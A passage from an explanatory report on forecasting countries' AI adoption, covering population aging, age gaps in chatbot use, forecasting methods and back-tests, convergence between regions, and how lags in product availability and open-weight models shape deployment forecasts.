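| Services | 1.1% | +0.3 | No |
| Under 20 employees | 0.9% | +0.3 | Borderline |
| 20 to 99 employees | 2.2% | +0.5 | No |
| 100 or more employees | 3.5% | +1.6 | Yes |
| Explicit AI only, all firms | 0.25% | +0.1 | Borderline |

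The effects are between a quarter and a half of each group's own adoption rate, which makes them closer together than they appear in the third column. The effect was clear in middle-income countries and borderline in low-income ones. The estimate for advanced economies was 0.7 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because their dependency ratios differ less.

According to the paper's abstract, the sector pattern reverses when the measure includes only explicit AI. The reversal is in how common AI is, since service firms were more likely than manufacturers to name it. It does not mean that aging has a larger effect in services, and Nguyen did not test that for explicit AI.

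Some figures in the paper's text also do not match its tables. The conclusion gives the main effect as 0.15 points instead of 0.6. The discussion of the instrumental-variable estimate gives 0.09 points where the table implies 0.9.

For that estimate, Nguyen took each country's age groups in 2000 and projected them forward using worldwide survival rates. The projection tracks the actual ratio very closely because people who are 65 today were already 40 in 2000. Like the past birth rates in the robot study, the projection rules out reverse causation. Nguyen acknowledges that it does not rule out a lasting national trait that favors both aging and automation.

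Two other results suggest such traits matter. First, where the ratio was 10 points higher, pay and output per worker were both more than 40% higher, even among countries with the same average income. A shortage of workers is unlikely to have so large an effect, so firms in older countries probably differ in other ways. Second, growth in the working-age population, a more direct measure of whether workers are becoming scarce, did not predict adoption.

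Other evidence fits the labor-scarcity explanation better. Aging had a larger effect on firms that spent more of their revenue on wages, and firms in countries with older populations were more likely to name a poorly educated workforce as their biggest obstacle. However, bad schools could also lead firms to make that complaint, whatever the population's age.

The sample has a higher proportion of large firms than a typical economy. When Nguyen weighted the firms to represent each country's private sector, the effect fell to about 0.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The weighted figure is the better guide for forecasting what share of a country's firms will adopt AI.

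The measure also misses most AI use. Denmark had the highest adoption rate in the sample, at 15.5%, far below its 42% in Eurostat's 2025 business survey. Companies whose staff draft emails with ChatGPT may not think of this as a new process, and companies that left the description blank count as non-adopters. Nguyen hand-coded 50 descriptions and agreed with Claude on 45, but did not check whether Claude was equally accurate in every language.

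The 589 firms that built AI or automation into what they sell were also more common in older countries, in both manufacturing and services. Nguyen suggests that they serve customers who are short of workers. Only 82 firms had adopted the technology in both their processes and their products, so this evidence is largely separate from the evidence on processes. It has the same weakness, because any trait that makes a country's firms inventive would produce the same pattern.

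### Workforce age in European industries

Cette and colleagues studied the age of employees instead of the age of the population. For each industry in their study of EU firms, they used the 2019 shares of workers aged 15 to 24, 25 to 49, and 50 and over, which the AI boom could not yet have changed.

AI use was highest in industries with many workers aged 25 to 49. Between 2021 and 2025, an industry one standard deviation above average in its share of these workers was about 0.1 standard deviations above average in extensive AI use, meaning use of at least three kinds of AI technology. In 2025 alone, the figure was 0.23. Industries with many workers under 25 used less AI. Industries with many workers over 50 also used less, but this relationship was only borderline statistically significant for extensive use and indistinguishable from zero for AI use in general.

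Workforce age made less difference to AI use in industries where AI can speed up more of the work. More than 35% of jobs in IT services are exposed to AI in this sense, compared with less than 8% in construction. In the most exposed industries, having a young workforce made little difference. Cette and colleagues suggest that AI helps inexperienced workers most, which would offset their disadvantage. For older workers, the difference between industries was smaller when the researchers measured exposure in other ways.

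Young workers are concentrated in hotels, restaurants and shops, where turnover is high and there may be less reason to invest in new tools. Leaving out these industries hardly changed the results. But the age pattern was clear only among industries with high turnover, so insecure jobs may explain part of it.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. A national shortage of workers raises wages in every industry, but Cette and colleagues subtract each country's average, which removes that effect and leaves only the differences between industries in the same country. Aging could therefore push all Italian firms toward AI while the industries with the oldest staff still trailed the rest.

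Neither study shows that national aging raises or lowers the use of generative AI. All the countries in the European study are advanced economies, the group in which Nguyen found no clear effect. Nguyen's clear results are mostly about factory automation, and the European evidence on workers over 50 is weak. A better test would track AI use across regions of one country that are aging at different speeds.

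### AI use by age

Surveys of individuals show that older people use AI less. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults.

| Age | Ever used a chatbot, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use daily, 2026 | Use at work, 2026 (employed adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 43% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 29% |
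| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 18% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 24% | – |

The two oldest groups were each about where the next younger group had been two years earlier, while people aged 30 to 49 had nearly caught up with the under-30s. The comparison is rough because Pew reworded the question in 2026. If older Americans keep following about two years behind, their low use today is mostly a delay. If many retired people have little need for a chatbot, older Americans' use will level off at a lower rate. The two years of data fit either possibility.

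The age gap is wider in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Of the people who had not used it, 64% said their main reason was that they had no need for it, and only 14% said they did not know how. A course in using chatbots would probably not change the minds of most of those who saw no need for AI.

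Students account for much of the age gap in AI use. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 39.3% of EU residents aged 16 to 24 used AI for formal education, compared with 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74. For work, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 15.1%, partly because many young people do not have jobs yet. Employed Americans in their thirties and forties use chatbots for work as much as those under 30, which fits the European finding that industries with many workers aged 25 to 49 use the most AI. An aging population should therefore lower national AI use mostly because fewer people use it for schoolwork and leisure, and lower business use mostly because more workers are over 50.

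### How much the age mix matters

If people in every country used AI at the same rate as Americans their age, national rates would differ only because of the age mix. The calculation below uses approximate population shares by age for Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, and Nigeria, which has one of the youngest.

| Age | American rate | Share of adults, Japan | Share of adults, Nigeria |
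|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 28% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 24% | 14% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 34% | 6% |
| **Implied national rate** | 49% | 44% | 58% |

Japan's rate is 0.14 × 66 + 0.28 × 61 + 0.24 × 42 + 0.34 × 23, or about 44%. The difference in age mix changes the rate by only 14 percentage points, even between countries this far apart in age.

The effect on Microsoft's AI User Share would be smaller still, because that measure leaves out everyone over 64. If people aged 15 to 17 use AI as much as those aged 18 to 29, the implied rates for ages 15 to 64 are 56% in Japan and 61% in Nigeria, a difference of 5 points. A sharper fall in use with age would widen the difference, to about 10 points if people aged 50 to 64 used AI at a third of the young adults' rate instead of nearly two-thirds.

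Age mix therefore explains very little of the gap in AI use between Japan and South Korea. In the second quarter of 2026, use was 16 points higher in South Korea, but the two countries' working-age populations are split among these age groups in almost the same proportions. Japanese people may instead use AI less than South Koreans of the same age, for reasons such as how well models have handled the two languages.

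Most of the difference in AI use between countries remains when comparing people of the same age, so a forecast based only on age structure would miss it. Among Europeans aged 16 to 24, generative AI use in 2025 ranged from 44.1% in Romania and 47.2% in Italy to 83.5% in Greece, according to figures in Business Forum's *Eurostat* (2026) and Cyprus Mail.

### Median age and income

Countries with older populations appear to use more AI than countries with younger ones in a simple comparison. The table shows Microsoft's estimates of AI use for the first half of 2025 next to approximate median ages.

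| Country | Median age | GDP per person | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 18 | About $1,300 | 12% |
| Pakistan | 21 | About $1,400 | 10% |
| Jordan | 25 | $4,456 | 25.4% |
| Indonesia | 30 | $4,876 | 11.7% |
| Vietnam | 33 | $4,282 | 21.2% |
| South Korea | 46 | $33,121 | 25.9% |
| Spain | 46 | $33,509 | 39.7% |
| Japan | 50 | $33,767 | 16.7% |

AI use averages 27% in the three oldest countries and 16% in the five youngest. But the three oldest are also several times richer than the rest, and AI use rises with income. Among the three countries with incomes of about $33,000, Japan is the oldest and has the lowest AI use. Among the three with incomes between $4,000 and $5,000, Jordan is the youngest and has the highest AI use, but Vietnam has higher use than Indonesia, which is younger. The apparent advantage of old countries disappears among countries with similar incomes, but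 eight hand-picked countries are not enough to establish how age affects AI use.

The same problem affects larger samples. In Nguyen's data, the correlation between the old-age dependency ratio and the logarithm of GDP per person is 0.72, and adding income to the regression reduced the estimated effect of aging by a fifth. A forecaster who fitted AI use to age alone would attribute much of the effect of income to aging, and would wrongly predict that a middle-income country such as Thailand will use more AI simply because its population is aging.

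If aging slows economic growth and slower growth reduces AI use, the estimate that holds income constant leaves out that part of aging's effect.

### How fast an older workforce should adopt AI

Aging may make fast automation more harmful, even if it gives firms more reason to automate. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over a fixed set of routine jobs along an S-shaped curve. In the model, displaced workers queue for retraining, which has limited capacity. Older workers finish retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up and leave the workforce permanently.

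Faster adoption lengthens the queue, and a long queue drives out more older workers than younger ones. Fast adoption and an older workforce therefore do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In the model, when more of the displaced workers are old, the best speed of adoption is lower and spending on retraining is more valuable.

Levy Yeyati gives inconsistent figures for the best speed when 75% of displaced workers are young: 0.35 in one part of the paper and 0.26 in another, on the same scale as b in the diffusion curve. Only the direction of the result is usable, and it depends partly on the assumption that an older worker's permanent exit costs society 50% more than a younger worker's, although the older worker has fewer working years left to lose.

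There is better evidence that older workers are more likely to leave the workforce. In a January 2024 survey of Americans who had lost their jobs, about 4% of those aged 20 to 34 had left the workforce, compared with 6% of those aged 35 to 54 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67 (Levy Yeyati, 2026, *Too fast to adjust*). The survey recorded their status at only one point in time, so some may have returned to work later.

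The model in this second paper compares two transitions that automate the same amount of work. When AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level of adoption, 8% of displaced workers leave the workforce permanently, compared with 26% when it takes 4.4 years. The faster transition is worthwhile only if AI's remaining productivity gains exceed 7.2%.

These figures assume that AI eventually automates 35% of work and that the economy can absorb about 2.6% of the workforce a year. If AI automates 25% of work instead, the gain needed falls to 3.8%. The model gives workers of every age the same chance of leaving, even though older people leave more often in its data, so the 26% is not an estimate for an especially old country.

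Both models are about how fast adoption should happen rather than how fast it will. An employer who replaces a clerk with software does not pay for the clerk's years out of work, so firms in countries with older populations have no reason of their own to adopt more slowly. Governments could slow them with stricter rules on dismissals, or they could spend more on retraining.

The workers AI displaces may also be young. Levy Yeyati cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which the unemployment gap between Americans under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened by about 0.6 percentage points since generative AI began to spread, mostly in jobs that AI can do. In an extension of the model, AI displaces mainly young workers at first and older ones later, but older workers still make up a disproportionate share of those who never return to work.

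Both models leave out automation through retirement. When a 65-year-old bookkeeper retires, the employer can give the work to software without dismissing anyone. Such retirements are most common in aging countries, so the models probably overstate the harm of fast adoption there, at least in occupations where workers retire as quickly as AI takes over their work.

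## How to forecast a country's AI adoption

Income, internet access, language, industry and age each explain part of the gap in AI adoption between countries, but they don't by themselves give a forecast, such as the share of Vietnamese people who will use AI in 2029. The usual ways to project from today's figures are to assume that the country will follow the path of a leader, to extend its own adoption curve, to predict its use from its characteristics, or to combine its data with those of similar countries.

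The forecaster also has to pick a measure. The examples here use Microsoft's AI User Share, which covers the most countries and comes out every quarter, so they are forecasts of what Microsoft will report, including its errors. A forecast of Eurostat's figure for Denmark would start about 20 percentage points higher than a forecast of Microsoft's.

### Carrying forward a usage lag

This method needs the country's current level of use and the past figures of a leading country. The forecaster finds the date when the leader was at the same level, assumes the lag between the two countries will stay constant, and uses the leader's later figures as the forecast.

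Japan's AI User Share was 24.7% in June 2026. Going by Microsoft's growth figures since October 2024, South Korea passed that level about 1.1 years earlier and the United States about 1.3 years earlier. Japan's share will be about 40% in June 2027 if it stays 1.1 years behind South Korea, or about 31% if it stays 1.3 years behind the United States. The forecasts are 9 points apart because South Korea's share later grew much faster than the United States' did. Japan gained 8 points in the last year, so the forecast based on the United States looks more realistic.

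A constant lag also assumes that the follower will repeat the leader's history at the same pace. But a new model reaches both countries on the same day, so the follower can gain quickly from a technology the leader did not have at that stage. A follower with slower growth or a lower saturation level will fall further behind. A lag of 1.3 years also gives a forecast only 1.3 years ahead, and going beyond that requires forecasting the leader too.

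### Fitting a logistic curve

The logistic formula becomes a straight line when it is rearranged:

ln(share / (K − share)) = a + b·t

The forecaster chooses a saturation level K, calculates the left-hand side for each past figure, and extends the line through the results. In the Global South, the AI User Share rose from 13.1% in June 2025 to 16.2% in June 2026. The table shows when it would reach 28.8%, the North's level in June 2026, for two values of K.

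| Step | K = 80% | K = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: ln(13.1 / (K − 13.1)) | −1.631 | −0.720 |
| June 2026: ln(16.2 / (K − 16.2)) | −1.371 | −0.385 |
| b, the change over one year | 0.260 | 0.335 |
| Target: ln(28.8 / (K − 28.8)) | −0.575 | 0.944 |
| Distance from June 2026 to the target | 0.796 | 1.329 |
| Years needed (distance ÷ b) | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The South would reach the North's 2026 level in mid-2029 or mid-2030. The ceiling has little effect on that date but a much larger effect on later ones. The next table extends the same two figures with three ceilings.

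| K | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2030 | June 2035 | Years to reach 28.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 25.8% | 29.4% | 7.3 |
| 40% | 19.5% | 22.8% | 28.9% | 37.3% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 33.4% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

All three curves pass exactly through both data points, because two points cannot determine three unknowns (a, b and K). More data from the early years would help little. On a logistic curve, use grows each year by a proportion of roughly b × (1 − share/K). While the share is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 whatever K is, so a slightly higher b can make up for a lower ceiling.

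Forecasts for June 2027 that assume adoption ceilings of 40% and 80% differ by only 0.3 points. The South's quarterly gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.8 in the first half of 2026, so ordinary fluctuations are larger than that difference. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling only once growth has clearly slowed, when the forecast is less useful.

Estimates of an adoption ceiling from early data can therefore be badly wrong. When Misra and colleagues plotted AI use against income in 2025, they saw use leveling off at 25% to 40% and suggested this might be a ceiling under current conditions. Five economies were above 40% at the time, and twelve were a year later.

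It is safer to take the ceiling, K, from other evidence and try several values. About 66% of people in the South are online, so a ceiling of 80% there would require many more to get connected. AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates reached 73.3% in June 2026, so a ceiling above 70% is possible in at least some countries.

### Regression on a country's characteristics

A regression needs no past data on the country itself. It can take this form:

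ln(share) = β0 + β1·ln(GDP per person) + β2·internet access + β3·language + β4·office jobs + β5·age + error

The forecaster estimates the coefficients from countries that have data, projects the country's income, internet access and other characteristics to the target year, and enters them into the equation. Age projections are reliable because most of the people who will be of working age in 2035 are already alive. Hardly any projections exist of how well AI models will handle Lao or Amharic, even though that ability may change faster than anything else in the equation.

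The method's main weakness is that it compares countries at one time, while most growth in AI use happens in all countries at once. Norway's income per person is 35 times India's and its AI User Share is 3.2 times as high, which implies an income elasticity of about 0.33. If India's income per person grew by 6% a year for five years, that elasticity would predict a rise of about 10% in its AI use. Microsoft reports that India's share rose 11%, from 14.2% to 15.7%, in the second half of 2025 alone.

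Better and cheaper AI raises β0, the part of the equation that is the same for every country. Anyone forecasting with a regression therefore needs to fit it for several dates and forecast β0 separately, which again requires choosing a curve.

When forecasting from a regression on income and internet access, it is usually better to keep the current gap between a country's actual and predicted AI use, or to let it shrink slowly. The regression would predict far too high a level for Kuwait, for example, so a forecast that ignored the gap would show Kuwait's AI use jumping as soon as the forecast began. Countries tend to stay above or below the level the regression predicts. The ten economies with the highest use in the first half of 2025 were still the top ten a year later.

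A regression is most useful for countries without usage data and for questions such as how much AI use might rise if a country connected another 20% of its people.

### A pooled model

A pooled model fits a curve to every country at the same time and assumes that similar countries have similar curves. Statisticians call it a hierarchical or multilevel model. For country i at time t:

ln(share_it / (K_i − share_it)) = a_i + b_i·t + e_it

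a_i = α0 + α1·x_i + u_i

b_i = γ0 + γ1·x_i + v_i

The first equation is the logistic curve, with e_it for measurement error. In the other two, the country's characteristics x_i, such as income and internet access, predict its starting point and speed, and u_i and v_i are the amounts by which the country differs from those predictions. The forecaster assumes that these differences average zero and estimates their typical size from the data. The forecaster can set K_i in advance, as before, or give it its own equation.

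For each country, the model then takes a weighted average of two estimates of speed:

estimated b_i = w_i × (speed in the country's own data) + (1 − w_i) × (speed predicted from similar countries)

w_i = τ² / (τ² + s_i²)

Here s_i is the standard error of the country's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of v_i, or how much similar countries usually differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similar countries have an average speed of 0.30 and τ is 0.10. A country with little data has an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, so its weight w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and the model estimates its speed at 0.34. A country with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.05 has a weight of 0.8 and a speed of 0.46.

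Microsoft pools more crudely, by blending national figures with the global average. For a country such as Ethiopia, it uses a regional average, which amounts to setting w_i to zero, and Ethiopia has the same figure as Somalia.

A pooled model run on Microsoft's figures therefore pools some countries twice. Twelve West African economies, for example, all rose from 8.7% to 9.3% in late 2025, and the model should treat them as one observation. Otherwise, it will underestimate τ, the variation among similar countries, and pull every other country too strongly toward the average.

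Pooling is also least accurate for countries that really are unusual. It would have lowered the forecast for South Korea just as use there was starting to rise quickly.

### Testing a forecast on past data

A forecaster can back-test a method by using only earlier figures to forecast the latest ones, then measuring the errors. The test needs a simple rule as a baseline, because a method that cannot beat it is not worth the extra work.

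Microsoft publishes its figures for every economy as a public dataset, which makes such a test possible. The forecasts below use only the two figures for 2025 to predict June 2026. The logistic forecast fits a separate curve to each country, with a ceiling of 80%. The baseline assumes use grows by 8% every six months in every country, the worldwide rate in the second half of 2025. News reports on Microsoft's second-quarter results, by RYT9, 凤凰网 and others, give the actual figures for 14 countries.

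| Country | Logistic forecast | Same growth everywhere | Actual, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 67.8% | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.0% | 65.7% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 47.5% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| France | 47.1% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 47.5% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Spain | 43.9% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| New Zealand | 43.4% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| United Kingdom | 41.4% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
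| Netherlands | 41.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qatar | 40.9% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| South Korea | 35.8% | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 30.4% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 21.7% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.5% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| Average error, in points | 2.4 | 2.3 | – |

The logistic curves did no better than the baseline, and all 14 of their forecasts were too low. Adding each country's late-2025 gain a second time gives the same average error, 2.4 points, and again all 14 forecasts are too low. With only two data points per country, the choice of method mattered much less than the faster growth almost everywhere in 2026. The baseline predicted worldwide adoption of 17.6%, and the actual figure was 18.8%.

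The choice of countries exaggerates the miss. The 14 are the ten with the highest use plus four that journalists singled out, mostly for their growth, so they are more likely than others to have beaten a forecast. The timing of the data may exaggerate it too. If Microsoft's half-year figures are averages for the whole six months, about seven and a half months separate the second figure from the third, rather than six. Allowing for this would raise the forecasts by about 0.7 points, less than a third of the average miss.

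The baseline's largest error was for South Korea, which it missed by 7.5 points. Its errors for the other 13 countries averaged 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the South Korea error was more than three standard deviations above that average. If errors followed a normal distribution, a miss that large would be unlikely even among all 111 economies with their own estimates. Error bars based on a normal distribution are therefore too narrow, and a distribution that allows for occasional large errors is a better choice.

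Surprises also tend to be upward. A viral image feature or a free chatbot can add many users within weeks, as DeepSeek did in China, but people rarely stop using AI all at once. In the second half of 2025, adoption figures fell only in Jamaica and Ukraine, by 0.1 points each. The range above the central forecast should therefore be wider than the range below it.

A curve that passes exactly through two points leaves no errors from which to calculate a range, so the fit gave no indication of how uncertain the 35.8% forecast for South Korea was. The errors from a back-test on other countries are a better guide to how wide the range should be. Part of the error is common to all countries, so averaging many national forecasts does not remove it. A forecast for the whole of Asia therefore needs a range almost as wide, in proportion, as one for a typical Asian country.

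South Korea's own trend helped somewhat in forecasting its later growth. The country gained 4.8 points in late 2025, the most of any country, and 9.9 points in the next six months, the most among the 14. The logistic forecast, which used that trend, missed by 4.8 points instead of 7.5. Treating the first jump as a passing craze would have led to a worse forecast.

### Whether countries are converging

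Any forecast beyond a few years depends on whether countries with low use will catch up. The most optimistic evidence comes from American states, where Anthropic estimated that use of Claude per person could become equal within two to five years. Its model assumes that every state is moving toward an index of 1, the national average:

index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

If β is 0.77, a state's index falls from 2 to 1.71 after three months and 1.51 after six. If β is 1, the index stays at 2. If β is 0.99, which Anthropic considers typical of important technologies in the twentieth century, the gap takes about 17 years to halve.

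A simple regression of the November 2025 index on the August one gave a β of 0.77, which is probably too low because of sampling noise. If a state with a true index of 1 happened to score 1.2 in August, it would probably score about 1 in November, which would look like convergence although nothing had changed. To reduce this bias, Anthropic used each state's mix of jobs, which does not depend on which conversations were sampled, as an instrument for its August index. This gave a β of 0.89, or 0.86 when larger states counted for more. At those rates, 90% of the gap would close in four to five years, but the estimates are imprecise, and the 0.86 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from no convergence.

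The assumption that all states are heading for the same level is also doubtful. The states that use Claude most have many computing jobs, and those jobs will not spread evenly across the country in five years. States may be converging toward different levels, with Washington, D.C. permanently above Mississippi.

The ten highest-use states' share of use per person later fell from 40% to 38%, which fits the slower estimates. If use were equal, their share would be about 20%, so the excess fell by a tenth, from about 20 points to 18. That matches a β of about 0.9 if the fall took one quarter.

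Between countries, Anthropic found neither catching up nor falling behind from August to November 2025, and after that use became slightly more concentrated.

In Microsoft's data, AI use grew by 26% in the Global North and 24% in the Global South over the year to June 2026, and the gap between them widened in percentage points. This is a bad sign for the South, because if both regions were on the same logistic curve, the South should grow faster in proportion, being further from the ceiling. In the second half of 2025, use rose by an average of 8% in the ten countries or regions where it was lowest and 6% in the ten where it was highest. If they all shared the same adoption speed and a ceiling of 80%, the lowest ten should have grown about twice as fast as the highest ten.

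The logistic formula gives two possible explanations. If both regions have a ceiling of 80%, the South is climbing more slowly, with a speed b of 0.26 compared with 0.34 in the North, but it eventually catches up. If the South's ceiling is 40%, its speed is also 0.34, and it levels off at half the North's level. One year of data is not enough to tell which is right, so a long-range forecast should include both.

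### How past AI forecasts fared

Few people have published forecasts of AI use by country, so the best available track record is for forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by a small amount.

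Revenue was one of the larger misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, though more optimistic than most.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a better forecasting record in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyzes a survey run by another organization, AI Digest. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Like the misses Todd found, the misses on OSWorld and Cybench were underestimates.

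Todd suggests correcting company leaders' predictions by assuming that what they expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. That rule may not hold for long, because it comes from a single period of unusually fast progress. When most forecasters err in the same direction at the same time, their errors are closer to one observation than to hundreds of independent ones.

The correction for low revenue forecasts also does not carry over directly to adoption. Revenue is the number of users multiplied by what each one spends, so it can double when programmers and companies use AI more heavily, even if no new people start using it. The world's AI User Share rose by about 25% in the year to June 2026, much more slowly than the revenue of the leading companies. Low revenue forecasts are therefore not in themselves a reason to double a forecast of Indonesia's adoption.

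The back-test supports a smaller correction for adoption. Forecasts that extended the trends of 2025 were about 2 points too low after six months, so a forecaster could raise the central estimate slightly and the upper end of the range by more. Growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026, when the world's share rose by 1.0 points after a rise of 1.5, so it is risky to assume that adoption will continue to exceed the trend.

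AI systems can now provide a second opinion on a forecast. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind them. It is less clear how well they handle other types of question, such as conditional ones. An AI's forecast of the figure Microsoft will report for Thailand next June therefore deserves more trust than its estimate of how much higher that figure would be if the Thai government paid for chatbot subscriptions.

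### A procedure for one country

Thailand's AI User Share rose from 9.1% in June 2025 to 13.4% in June 2026. A forecaster could estimate its level in June 2027 as follows.

1. Write down a question that someone can check later, such as "What AI User Share will Microsoft report for Thailand for the second quarter of 2027?"
2. Check that the country's figures are its own. If several neighbors have identical figures, they are a regional average, and the forecast is really for the region.
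3. Calculate the country's speed and that of similar countries. With a ceiling of 80%, b is 0.45 for Thailand and 0.26 for the Global South. With so little data, an equal weighting is reasonable, which gives 0.355 and a forecast of 17.8%.
4. Repeat with other ceilings. With a ceiling of 40%, the forecast is 17.5%, so the ceiling hardly matters for one year. For 2035 it would matter more than anything else.
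5. Compare the result with simpler methods. If Thailand's use grew by 25%, as the world's did last year, it would reach 16.7%. Thailand is about ten months behind the average for the Global South, and carrying that lag forward also gives a little under 17%.
6. Look for reasons to depart from these numbers. Thai-language models may improve, a popular app may add an assistant, or the government may restrict a product. Give each one a probability, and count only changes that the recent trend does not already include.
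7. Set the range using errors from a back-test, and make it wider above than below. The six-month logistic forecasts for Japan and South Korea were too low by about 14% of their value. Allowing for twice that over a year gives an upper end of about 22%. A lower end of 15% would allow for growth to slow by more than half.
8. Ask an AI forecaster the same question, without showing it the answer, and look for the reason if its estimate falls outside the range.
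9. Update the forecast when Microsoft publishes new figures, and keep the old versions. After a few quarters, the record will show whether the ranges were too narrow.

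## What adoption lags mean for forecasts of AI deployment

*Deployment* is the actual use of an AI capability in work or daily life. It includes how much people use AI and what they get done with it, which a forecast that 17% of Thais will use AI next year doesn't cover. How soon a new capability has effects depends on the country, but many deployment forecasts start from the date when a model will first be able to do a task and assume that the effects follow soon after.

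### From a capability to its use

The effects of an AI capability depend on its availability, its adoption and how intensively people use it. Suppose a laboratory builds a model in January 2027 that can do ten hours of the work in an average worker's 40-hour week. The table shows what happens next in two hypothetical countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model exists | January 2027 | January 2027 |
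| Availability: a product goes on sale | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Adoption: workers who use it in January 2030 | 60% | 16% |
| Intensity: hours of work each user gives it per week | 5 | 2 |
| Hours per week, averaged over all workers | 3.0 | 0.32 |

A forecaster who considered only AI's capability would predict ten hours in both countries, which is about 3 times too many for A and 31 times too many for B. Cutting every country's forecast by the same proportion would not fix this, because the forecast for B is too high by a much larger factor.

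A's adoption rate is 3.75 times B's, and its users spend 2.5 times as many hours on the product, so A's hours of use per person are about nine times B's. B's adoption is low partly because the product arrived there late. If B's diffusion curve has a ceiling of 60% and a speed (b) of 1, an April 2027 arrival would have brought adoption to about 26% by 2030, still less than half of A's level.

Rich countries also differ in how intensively they use AI. Survey figures from Bick and colleagues imply that the average American who uses AI at work spends at least 1.8 times as long with it as the average user in Germany, France or Italy.

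People may also ignore a capability that they already have. ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, in late 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Use of thinking models rose sharply once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to thinking automatically.

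### Weighting countries

Combining national forecasts requires deciding how much weight to give each country. Suppose Country A has 50 million workers and a GDP of $5 trillion, and Country B has 200 million workers and a GDP of $2 trillion. Average AI use in 2030 is 0.86 hours a week if weighted by workers and 2.2 hours if weighted by GDP.

GDP weights suit questions about world output, because a 1% gain in productivity adds $50 billion in A and $20 billion in B. Microsoft's world figure of 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026 is an average over people. The Global North produces roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates, so an average weighted by output would be about 24%.

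Weighting countries by population suits questions about how many people encounter something through AI, such as bad medical advice or flattery. By Microsoft's figures for late 2025, India had about 155 million AI users and the United States about 60 million, although Americans were nearly twice as likely to use AI.

Neither weight works for forecasting misuse. A criminal group needs only one capable model and a few skilled members, and its victims can live anywhere. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A forecast of this kind of risk should start from the date when attackers can get a capable model, and average adoption hardly matters. Slow adoption can even raise the risk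 if the slow adopters are defenders who take weeks to install an update.

### How quickly capabilities become available

The people who build a model use it first, and some companies then offer it only to approved customers. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model sold in two ways. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for cybersecurity and biomedical organizations that apply for it. Months later, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model of similar ability.

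*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delay since the capability first existed may be longer.

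Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a forecaster who uses the lag at release will underestimate the typical lag. If every release were 64 days behind and a new one came out every four months, the average lag would be about four months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for the first part of 2026.

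Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag also depends on who can see the test questions.

| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
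|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months (China), 6 months (United States) | Raschka |
| General ability, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
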